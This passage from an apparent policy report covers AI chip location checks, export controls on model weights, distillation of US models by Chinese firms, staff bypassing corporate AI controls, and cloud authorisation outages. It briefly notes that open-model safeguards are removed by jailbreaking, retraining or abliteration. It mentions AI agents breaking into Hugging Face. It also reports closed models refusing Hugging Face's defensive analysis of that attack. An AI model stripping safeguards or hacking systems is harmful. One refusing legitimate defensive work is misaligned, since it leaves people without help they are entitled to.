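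Random returns would let BIS check chips without sending out inspectors. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy. The method can catch large diversions with few requests. If a company has sold 10% of its chips to China, a random request for 30 chips has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the diverted ones. But a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Singapore in an afternoon, so a smuggler who can still reach the chips may be able to return the requested ones in time. Requiring owners to use a commercial shipping company, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, makes this harder only if BIS checks where the parcel started.

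### What a system would cost and who would run it

CSET compared timed replies with physical inspections, video inspections, mailed-in chips, inventory software and other ways to locate a device, judging each on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It recommends a central system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Inspections become expensive as the number of chips grows, while a single landmark can time many chips. CSET is less favourable to mailed-in chips than Avellar and Grunewald are.

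Cost estimates have risen since the idea first attracted attention. In 2024 IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the chips' firmware (their built-in control software), plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Over five years that comes to roughly $13 million to $63 million. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". None of these sums is large for the industry. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026.

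CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but its stronger reservation is that the methods have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. The physics supports this view, since a smuggler who lets a chip stop responding gives the regulator a reason to investigate but can keep using the chip.

The two studies also disagree about who should run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald would give the job to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, which already write the firmware. CSET prefers an independent organisation certified by BIS to avoid conflicts of interest, since a company that profits from every sale has little reason to look hard for chips that ended up in China. CSET also wants a single body to keep track of where each chip belongs, even after several resales. Companies could choose their own methods at first, and BIS could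 require the best ones after a trial.

### What Nvidia and Congress have done

Nvidia has its own system, Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system estimates location from this data and from communication delays. It covers more than 100,000 chips.

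On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia will also check sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Three days after the announcement, a Senate committee questioned chief executive Jensen Huang about how Nvidia chips had reached China. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the measures to matter most to Nvidia's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

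The number of chips covered is weak evidence that the system stops smuggling, because the program runs on servers the customer controls, and a dishonest customer can leave out any it wants to hide. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that cryptographic proof of a chip's identity works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the system collects data without that proof. Nvidia has given no timetable for the requirement and, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes, has disclosed no penalty for ignoring it, though it could presumably refuse to sell more chips.

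The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

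On December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that the Act needed to enter the final defence bill. Bloomberg's Eastland reported that lawmakers had changed the text very little and expected to release the package within days. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it.

According to Eastland, the Act would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversions. Inventory monitoring could be little more than a customer's own list of its equipment, and CSET found inventory tools less robust than timed replies. If the department accepts either method, smugglers will prefer customers who use the weaker one.

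### Locating a chip and disabling it

A landmark can report that a chip has stopped responding, but it can't stop the chip. Some researchers want chips to enforce the rules themselves. IAPS mentions "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or slows down if its location can't be verified, much as some printers reject ink cartridges from another region.

A more developed proposal is the *offline licence*, a signed file that allows a chip to do a fixed amount of work. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, a meter inside the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles. A B200 runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, so a licence for 30 days of constant use would allow about 5.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles. When the count runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner installs a new licence. The chip needs no internet connection, since someone can carry the file to it.

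The licence has to resist copying and forgery. The issuer signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature. Each licence names one chip, so it doesn't work on another, and has a higher serial number than the last, so the owner can't reuse an old one. If the issuer renewed licences only for chips that answer a landmark quickly enough, a smuggled chip's licence would expire within a month and the chip would stop working.

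*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors all data entering or leaving the chip. The processor could report the chip's approximate location, measure how much computation it does, or block jobs that break a rule. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The processor could also require regular updates, for example every three months, and block the chip until the owner installs them.

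Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates how close such ideas are to use:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Usable now |
| Timed replies, in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Needs research |
| Meters on the chip | Needs research |
| Off switches on the chip | Needs research |
| Remote disabling | Needs research, and politically speculative |

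Much of the foundation already exists. Nvidia's H100 has a secret key burned in at the factory, checks its firmware as it starts, and counts its own operations. But Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and the firmware can access them, so an owner might tamper with them. Intel sells some processor functions through paid licences, which shows that licensing can work commercially when the customer has little reason to bypass it.

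Chips with off switches would need a new design. In one plan that Ansari reviews, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each need permission before a part of the chip could work. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100. The circuits would fit, but the delay is a problem. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough of the new chips are in use. Chips already smuggled would never have the switch. Petrie and colleagues also concede that early versions of their device might have to compromise on security.

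### Backdoors, feasibility and new risks

Calls in the United States for location checks on AI chips prompted China's top cybersecurity regulator to summon Nvidia over possible backdoors (hidden ways into a chip), according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. Nvidia has insisted that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that its text cannot be read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, one supporter says that timed replies give only a rough idea of where a chip is and show nothing about what a customer does with it.

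That answer is convincing for timed replies alone, but less so for Fleet Intelligence, which also sends operating data to a cloud service run by an American company. Anyone can inspect the open-source program to see what it collects, but they can't inspect the chip's own firmware. The clause in the Act only limits what the Act itself requires, so Nvidia could still add a switch voluntarily, and a later Congress could demand one. A Chinese buyer who reads the proposals for expiring licences has some reason to worry about where location checks may lead.

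An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might be technically impossible, according to Eastland. Nvidia's own product has considerably weakened that argument, and Avellar and Grunewald report that someone had already built a rudimentary version for the H100. The more lasting doubt is about how much real installations vary. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a tracking mandate doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips. Owners repair, resell and relocate equipment, and each legitimate move can look like a diversion until someone updates the register.

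Location checks can also create security risks. A landmark network is a new target for hackers, and a register of where the most advanced chips are would interest foreign spies. A data centre that does secret work may have no internet connection, so it would have to open one to respond to a landmark. CAIS Action Fund points out that the Act doesn't prescribe one technology and would allow periodic on-site audits for offline sites.

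Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which machines at one site regularly confirm that they are still near each other, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. These checks could reveal a missing chip to the owner of an offline site, but they wouldn't show a regulator where the group is, so someone would still have to visit.

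## Models that run outside any control plane

A timed reply can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not which model it is running. If the chip's owner has downloaded the model, requests never reach the developer's checks, so Anderson's condition that every access be checked is not met. The same happens when a competitor trains its own model on a provider's answers, or when an employee uses a personal account for company work.

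### What a developer loses by publishing weights

An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, and Anthropic said it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could do this partly because it runs Claude itself. If the same people had run Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on their own machines, Moonshot would have had no accounts to ban.

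A published model still contains the safeguards its developer trained into it, but users can get past them by retraining the model or jailbreaking it, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. A technique called abliteration removes these safeguards. The developer cannot recall a released copy.

Weaker safeguards can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because the work looked like hacking. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the company then used a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems. Open weights make such help available to everyone, including attackers, whereas trusted access is meant to provide it to vetted organisations.

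Running a large model takes few chips by the standards of export law. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, reports that Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen family already have models with two trillion parameters or more. If each parameter takes 4 bits, a model of two trillion needs

2 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 10¹² bytes

or 1,000 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model, though it needs a few more for the text it is working on. The 13 chips have a combined TPP of about 206,000, less than 2% of the computing power that restricted companies may rent from a data centre before the November rule applies.

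### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites two measurements by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, a model about six months older.

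Kimi K3 may have narrowed the gap further. Moonshot announced it on July 16, and it topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures place it within one generation of the American frontier. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

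If the gap stays at six to eight months, a provider's checks on its customers keep a capability from a determined outsider for only about that long. Defenders can use that time to repair their software.

National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. OpenRouter's users are probably more price-conscious than most companies, so the share is likely lower elsewhere. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads.

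### Where export controls can still reach

Developers lose control of model weights once they are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, from the newsletter Dog Shirt Daily, gives two of the article's examples: the supply of computing power, and services that help users customise a model. Khawam sees legal and practical obstacles to controlling the weights themselves, and expects open models to remain widely available whatever the United States does.

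At both chokepoints, a company deals with an identifiable customer. Suppose a foreign arms maker gives an American firm its engineering documents and pays the firm to retrain Kimi K3 on them. The firm knows who is paying, can investigate the customer's owners and can refuse the work. If the arms maker has its own engineers, it doesn't need the firm. It still needs chips, but 13 H100s are a small order. Controls on computing power therefore work better against training, large-scale retraining or serving millions of users than against one organisation running a copy for itself.

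US export law also had a category for weights, 4E091, until the rule on rented chips deleted it in November 2026. The same rule removed a companion provision that extended American jurisdiction to weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, 4E091 required a license to send weights anywhere in the world if the model had taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train. It exempted all published weights, as well as closed models trained with fewer operations than the published model that had used the most.

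The second exemption would have narrowed the control as developers published larger open models. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the control would no longer have covered a closed American model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, however much better it was. Deleting the category therefore changed nothing for open models, but an American developer that copies a closed model's weights to a foreign data centre no longer needs a license under that category. The government could still try to stop such a transfer with a letter like the one Anthropic received.

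On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies would need a license to export a frontier model's weights, source code or architecture. A model would count as frontier if it has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the controls would not cover the use of certain AI services through an app, website or API.

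| Rule | Transfer of weights | Remote use of the model |
|---|---|---|
| US category 4E091, January 2025 | License for the largest closed models; published weights exempt | Outside the category |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026, since withdrawn | License for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | License for any foreign national |
| US rules since November 19, 2026 | No category of its own | No general rule for models |
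| China's draft, October 2026 | License above any one of three thresholds | Certain services outside the controls |

The Chinese approach fits the technology better, because weights contain a model's whole capability while an answer contains little of it. It could also take effect before publication, the only time a government can keep weights from spreading. But it isn't clear whether posting a model online would count as an export. While the draft is pending, companies must register certain transfers, including licensing a listed technology to someone abroad. Open-weight models usually come with a licence for anyone who downloads them, so publication may well qualify. The draft also includes "automatic licenses", and Colville leaves open whether these will be mere paperwork or a real control.

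The United States and China could each write their own rule because there is no settled international rule. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute, the way the multilateral export-control standards apply to AI models is open to interpretation.

### Banning or licensing open weights

In the summer of 2026, American policymakers considered measures that could have effectively banned Chinese open models in the United States. To enforce a ban, the government could order model-sharing sites to delete the files and cloud companies to stop offering the models, but a firm that already has a copy on its own server needs neither to run it.

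The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat that firm, an American startup's improved version of a Chinese model, or a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. Retraining changes a model's weights, so a list of banned files would miss the improved version. The government would have to trace which model each one was built from, often relying only on what the developer says.

In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged real risks but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote separately, citing a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia gains when more organisations buy chips to run their own models, but that doesn't make the argument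 about defenders wrong.

Anthropic did not sign the companies' letter. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), Anthropic supports open models where the risks are limited, but wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it too has a commercial interest. Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but thinks restricting access could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated actors.

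Testing before release is the strongest of these proposals, because a developer can't withdraw published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous, as it could with a closed model. The US government's risk review nonetheless excludes open-weight models, partly because of an industry campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, according to Tech Policy Press. A testing requirement would have less effect on Moonshot, which could publish from China without US approval.

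Requiring a license before publishing weights may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, raised this problem during the Biden administration, pointing out that the amendment protects computer source code. Protection for weights is harder to argue, because programmers read source code to learn how something works, and nobody can read the billions of numbers produced by training in the same way. An argument in favor is that researchers publish weights to share scientific results, much as they publish data.

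Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether model weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In older cases about licensing speech, US courts have required licensing officials to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. An unexplained letter like Lutnick's would be hard to defend if it forbade someone to publish weights and a court counted the weights as speech.

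### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. It can use distillation, sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Each question may be harmless, such as a request to fix a program or solve an equation, so a gateway that judges each one alone will allow it. With enough answers, the competitor's model gains part of the original's ability. If the competitor then publishes its weights, that ability is available to everyone.

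In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, released on September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' models. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these six Chinese companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The companies allegedly got around limits on where providers sell by using cloud services, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations".

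Anthropic had made similar accusations in February 2026, when it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The overall average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A provider can detect the copying only by combining activity across seemingly unrelated accounts.

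Detection therefore relies on patterns across accounts. The agencies advise providers to look for unusual prompts and networks, new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and subscriptions with far heavier use than their price suggests. They also recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers share information, since a campaign can split its requests among them. These checks will also flag some honest customers, such as a startup that launches a popular product.

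The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers so that the data is worth less. A copier who is blocked knows to move to another account, while one who gets slightly worse answers may not notice. But a wrongly suspected customer won't notice either, and may build a product on the degraded answers. Because that customer has no refusal to appeal, the provider needs much better evidence for this step than for a block.

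Providers have limited legal protection against distillation. In April, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that it is uncertain whether US laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit the practice. Senators had introduced a bill against distillation two weeks earlier. Providers can still close accounts that break their terms of service, but the copier will already have collected the model's answers.

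China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used across the industry, and that American developers have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry is right about the technique, which the agencies also call legitimate. Its comparison with American developers is weaker because the terms of access differ. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models. The agencies' complaint is largely about false accounts and hidden intermediaries, which a general defence of distillation does not address.

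The two governments also disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' strategy. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China can never get ahead of the United States because it copies, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson credited self-reliance. Reuters reported in November that two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor among several.

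The agencies' details leave room for doubt. Their list of the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Later versions of R1 and V3 may explain this. The agencies also write that Moonshot used significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The public had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3, so the data could probably have shaped only the last stage of training.

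The number of copied tokens doesn't determine how much distillation helps a developer. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, so even ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. But developers teach a model to reason and write code mostly in the final stages of training, which use much less data, and good answers from a stronger model are far more useful there than ordinary text. Distillation probably saves the Chinese companies time and money on those skills, but that doesn't establish that it forms the core of their work.

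### Staff who go around the company's controls

Employees who use AI outside a company's control plane usually bypass its gateway. For example, a claims handler who finds the approved tool slow can paste a customer's file into a personal AI account on her phone. The company then has no log and no contract with the provider that covers the file, and the gateway can't apply the company's rule about EU endpoints.

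Employees commonly use personal AI accounts for work, outside their company's controls. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting company information into public tools. People may under-report their own rule-breaking, but the figure also includes violations that didn't involve personal accounts.

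Netskope, a security company that filters its customers' internet traffic, reported in its *Cloud and Threat Report 2026* that 47% of the people using generative AI at its customers used personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier. The share using employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some people use both. Netskope sells tools to address this problem, and its customers have already chosen to monitor staff, so personal accounts may be more common at other companies. Netskope's network records also miss anything employees do on their own phones over a mobile network.

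The two trends fit the idea that an approved alternative draws people away from personal accounts, although companies may have tightened their blocks at the same time. But a company that offers only a weak model gives its staff a reason to use unapproved ones.

Companies combine the approved tool with controls on devices and networks. Administrators decide which programs and browser extensions may run on a managed laptop, and the company's network can block AI services it hasn't approved. A company can't block a service entirely if it also uses that service, so some providers let it mark its traffic so that people can sign in only with a company account. These controls don't cover personal phones, and they don't stop an employee from photographing a screen.

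A model that runs on an employee's own laptop is harder to detect because, once downloaded, it produces no network traffic for the company to inspect. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, for example, has about 20 billion parameters and fits on a good laptop, taking up roughly 10 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A local model protects confidentiality better than a personal account with an online AI service because the employee's files never leave the machine. Lohn notes that major US companies run Chinese models on their own servers for the same reason. But a local model that staff install themselves leaves no record of its answers, and if they connect it to other software as an agent, its actions never pass through the company's checks on tool calls.

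The company can still protect the data itself. If the personnel database lets an officer open 30 records a day and blocks bulk exports, those limits apply whichever model she uses, because the database checks each request before releasing any records.

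## Outages and compromise of the control plane itself

The personnel database can limit an officer to 30 records a day only while it can identify who is making each request. If the company's sign-in service goes down, the database has to either refuse all requests or accept them without verifying who sent them. Each check that a request must pass adds a way for the request to fail, and anyone who takes over a check can grant any access that the check could.

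### What a check in the path costs

Suppose the insurer's claims handler needs three services to get a summary of a file: the sign-in service, the gateway and the model. Each is up 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are up

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

or 99.7% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a single service is down for about 9 hours a year, while the claims handler is cut off for about 26.

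The insurer can reduce this downtime by running two gateways, either of which can handle any request. Both are then down only 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, about 32 seconds a year, and the claims handler's total falls to about 17.5 hours. This assumes that the gateways fail independently, which they don't if both load the same faulty policy.

### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Google has data centres around the world so that a failure in one region leaves the others running. According to Google's report on the outage, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints in full, that did not help because every region received the same policy data. The data goes to Service Control, a system that checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control.

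On May 29 Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code one region at a time. The release did not test the new code, which ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, because no such policy was in the system. On June 12, at about 10:45 am Pacific time, a policy of that kind entered the system with some fields blank and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

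Cedar would have skipped the faulty rule, but Service Control stopped answering, so programs could not get their requests authorised. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, notes that Google's services also authenticate to one another, so healthy services could not fetch the data they needed. According to its *Incident Review*, GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost its Pages web-hosting service completely because it relied on Google's storage. BTW Media notes that the outage did not directly affect machines that customers already had running.

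Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Google had built an off switch for the new check, and it was in place everywhere 40 minutes after the incident began. In one large region, us-central1, all the copies of Service Control then restarted at once and overloaded the policy database, so full recovery there took about 2 hours 40 minutes. The usual remedy is for each program to wait a random time before it tries again. If 10,000 programs spread their first attempts over a minute, the database gets about 167 requests a second instead of 10,000 at once. Google's early statement, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) copies, gave the length of the whole incident as three hours.

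Google promised to release policy data in stages as well as code, and to split Service Control into parts that fail open. Failing open is sensible for quota checks, since at worst a customer exceeds its quota for an hour. It would be dangerous for authorisation checks, and Google didn't distinguish between the two.

### AWS, October 19–20, 2025

The fault at AWS began in one region, northern Virginia, in the records that give the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the sequence:

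1. One program regularly writes a new plan of addresses, and three others apply the plans independently, so that the failure of one doesn't matter.
2. One of the three was running very late. It had checked, but only at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in force.
3. Another applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
4. The late program overwrote the new plan with its old one.
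5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force. DynamoDB's main address in the region pointed nowhere, and the programs could no longer repair it.

This is the same kind of mistake as when a gateway reuses its approval of a Frankfurt endpoint for a retry in Virginia. The check was correct, but its result was out of date by the time the program acted on it.

Engineers restored the addresses by hand in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about 14.5 hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them while the database was down. It tried to reconnect to so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, until engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Virtual machines that were already running stayed up. AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it.

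The failure reached other regions through services that depended on Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers who signed in to Redshift, an AWS data warehouse, with AWS user accounts couldn't run queries in any region, because Redshift looked up each user's groups on a server in Virginia. Customers who had created separate users inside Redshift were unaffected. Some customers also got errors when signing in to the AWS management console in other regions. The Zurich hospital's doctors should have been able to keep working, because their region checks permissions locally, but its administrators might not have been able to sign in. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

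### Outages at AI providers

OpenAI reported similar failures in 2026. On February 3 a configuration change introduced a type of data that the software didn't expect, much like Google's blank fields. On April 20 an overload hit the service that authorises ChatGPT requests, and the system's own retries made it worse (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI traced errors on July 21 to restarts of a database behind its identity services. On July 25 engineers removed a faulty configuration, but an automated system put it back because a bug had stopped the engineers' block from working.

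| Date (2026) | Provider | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 3 | OpenAI | Sign-in and ChatGPT conversations | 2 h 53 min |
| April 20 | OpenAI | Authorisation of ChatGPT requests | 1 h 42 min |
| April 28 | Anthropic | Authentication for the API, access to Claude.ai | 1 h 18 min |
| July 21 | OpenAI | New sign-ins | 22 min and 10 min |
| July 25 | OpenAI | Authentication and features that depend on it | 51 min and 34 min |

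The April 28 times come from Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). Claude users also saw an "authentication service unavailable" error on August 16, and Vaidyanathan reported in *Claude AI down* that Anthropic had not explained it.

OpenAI's four incidents lasted about six and a half hours in total, though not every user lost service each time. A service with 99.9% uptime is down for less than nine hours a year. The July 21 failure did the least damage. Users who had already signed in carried on, and the models kept answering, because neither needed the identity database at that moment.

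### Failing open or failing closed

Whether a check should fail open or fail closed depends partly on the usual ratio of good to bad requests. Suppose a company sends 10,000 requests in an hour and the check would normally refuse 0.1% of them. If the check fails open, 10 bad requests get through. If it fails closed, 9,990 good ones are blocked. Failing open does less harm only if a wrongly allowed request is less than 999 times as bad as a wrongly refused one.

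An attacker who knows that the check fails open can save bad requests for an outage, or cause one by flooding the check with traffic. The share of bad requests during the outage is then far above 0.1%. A check against deliberate attackers should fail closed even when its ordinary refusals seem minor.

Many systems have a third option, a weaker service that needs no check.

| System | When the check is down | Fallback |
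|---|---|---|
| Residency rule | Closed for endpoints abroad | Treat every file as restricted and send it to an EU endpoint |
| Safety filter on a strong model | Closed | Let a weaker model answer, as Anthropic does with requests its filters stop |
| Export rule on rented chips | Closed for new customers and extra chips | Let customers keep the chips they already have |
| Hospital records | Open for reading in an emergency, closed for deleting records or sending them out | Record each emergency use on a local machine and review it later |

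The hospital differs from the others because a wrong refusal can kill. A doctor who can't see a patient's allergies may give the wrong drug within minutes, while the hospital can later discipline an employee who snoops, so reading records should fail open. Sending a record outside the hospital should still fail closed, because the hospital can't take it back. Under the export rule, a wrong approval is worse than a wrong refusal, because the operator may break the law with a single approval, while a customer who waits a few hours for more chips loses little.

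Software also has to detect that a check has failed. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass an account-data system if that system did not respond properly. During the October outage, the system responded with invalid data, the bypass did not trigger, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A bypass could also trigger on implausible answers, such as refusals jumping from 0.1% to 100%. But an attack can cause the same jump, so for a security check it is safer to alert a person than to let requests through automatically.

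An enforcement point can avoid some of these choices by caching the rules and continuing to apply them when it loses contact with the decision point, as OpenChoreo's national data planes do. As part of its repair on April 20, OpenAI let the authorisation service keep its cached answers for longer. A disconnected site always depends on local copies.

### How fast a rule should spread

Google's faulty policy spread worldwide in seconds. With a staged rollout, a new rule goes to one region first, and to the others only if nothing breaks there. OpenAI also plans to test and monitor configurations for longer so that it can spot a fault before a configuration reaches every user.

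An urgent order doesn't leave time for a staged release. If a provider releases a rule in five stages and waits 30 minutes between them, the last region gets it after two hours. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply with the Commerce Department's letter. A provider therefore needs a faster route for a few pretested actions, such as disabling an account or a model, while ordinary rules still go out in stages. Google's off switch was one such action, and it still took 40 minutes.

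Removing one person's rights can also take longer than an administrator expects, because many systems rely on *tokens*, which are signed statements that the holder may use certain services until a certain time. A gateway can check the signature without asking the sign-in service, which keeps the system fast and lets it keep working if that service goes down. But the gateway will also accept a dismissed employee's token until it expires.

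Suppose a personnel officer loses her job at 9:00. The sign-in service updates its copy of the staff list every 5 minutes, so it may give her agent a new token just before 9:05. The token lasts 60 minutes. The gateway remembers each "allow" for 10 minutes without looking at the token again, so it may accept the agent's calls until 10:15. The longest possible delay is the sum of the three:

delay = staff-list update + token lifetime + remembered decision = 5 + 60 + 10 = 75 minutes

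An agent that makes one call a second can make 4,500 calls in those 75 minutes. The database's limit of 30 records a day would stop it much earlier, because the limit applies even if news of the dismissal hasn't reached the database.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay but make the company more dependent on the sign-in service. The table is for a million users, with the 5-minute update and the 10-minute memory unchanged.

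| Token lifetime | A revoked right can last | Signed-in staff can work through an outage of | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Up to 20 minutes | At most 15 minutes | 3,333 |
| 1 hour | Up to 1 h 15 min | At most 1 h 10 min | 278 |
| 8 hours | Up to 8 h 15 min | At most 8 h 10 min | 35 |

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft, recommends that tokens last no more than one hour and that cloud providers let customers choose the lifetime. It acknowledges that systems using these tokens can't always revoke them everywhere at once. A gateway can instead look up every token in a central database, which makes revocation immediate but adds a service that every request depends on. A company can also keep hour-long tokens and have its gateways fetch a short list of revoked ones every minute, but it then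 has to decide what the gateways do when they can't fetch the list.

### What one stolen key can grant

Someone who steals the key that signs tokens can forge them. The gateway will find the signature valid and correctly apply the rules for whatever identity is in the token, so the thief can pose as the claims handler or as the administrator who edits the rules.

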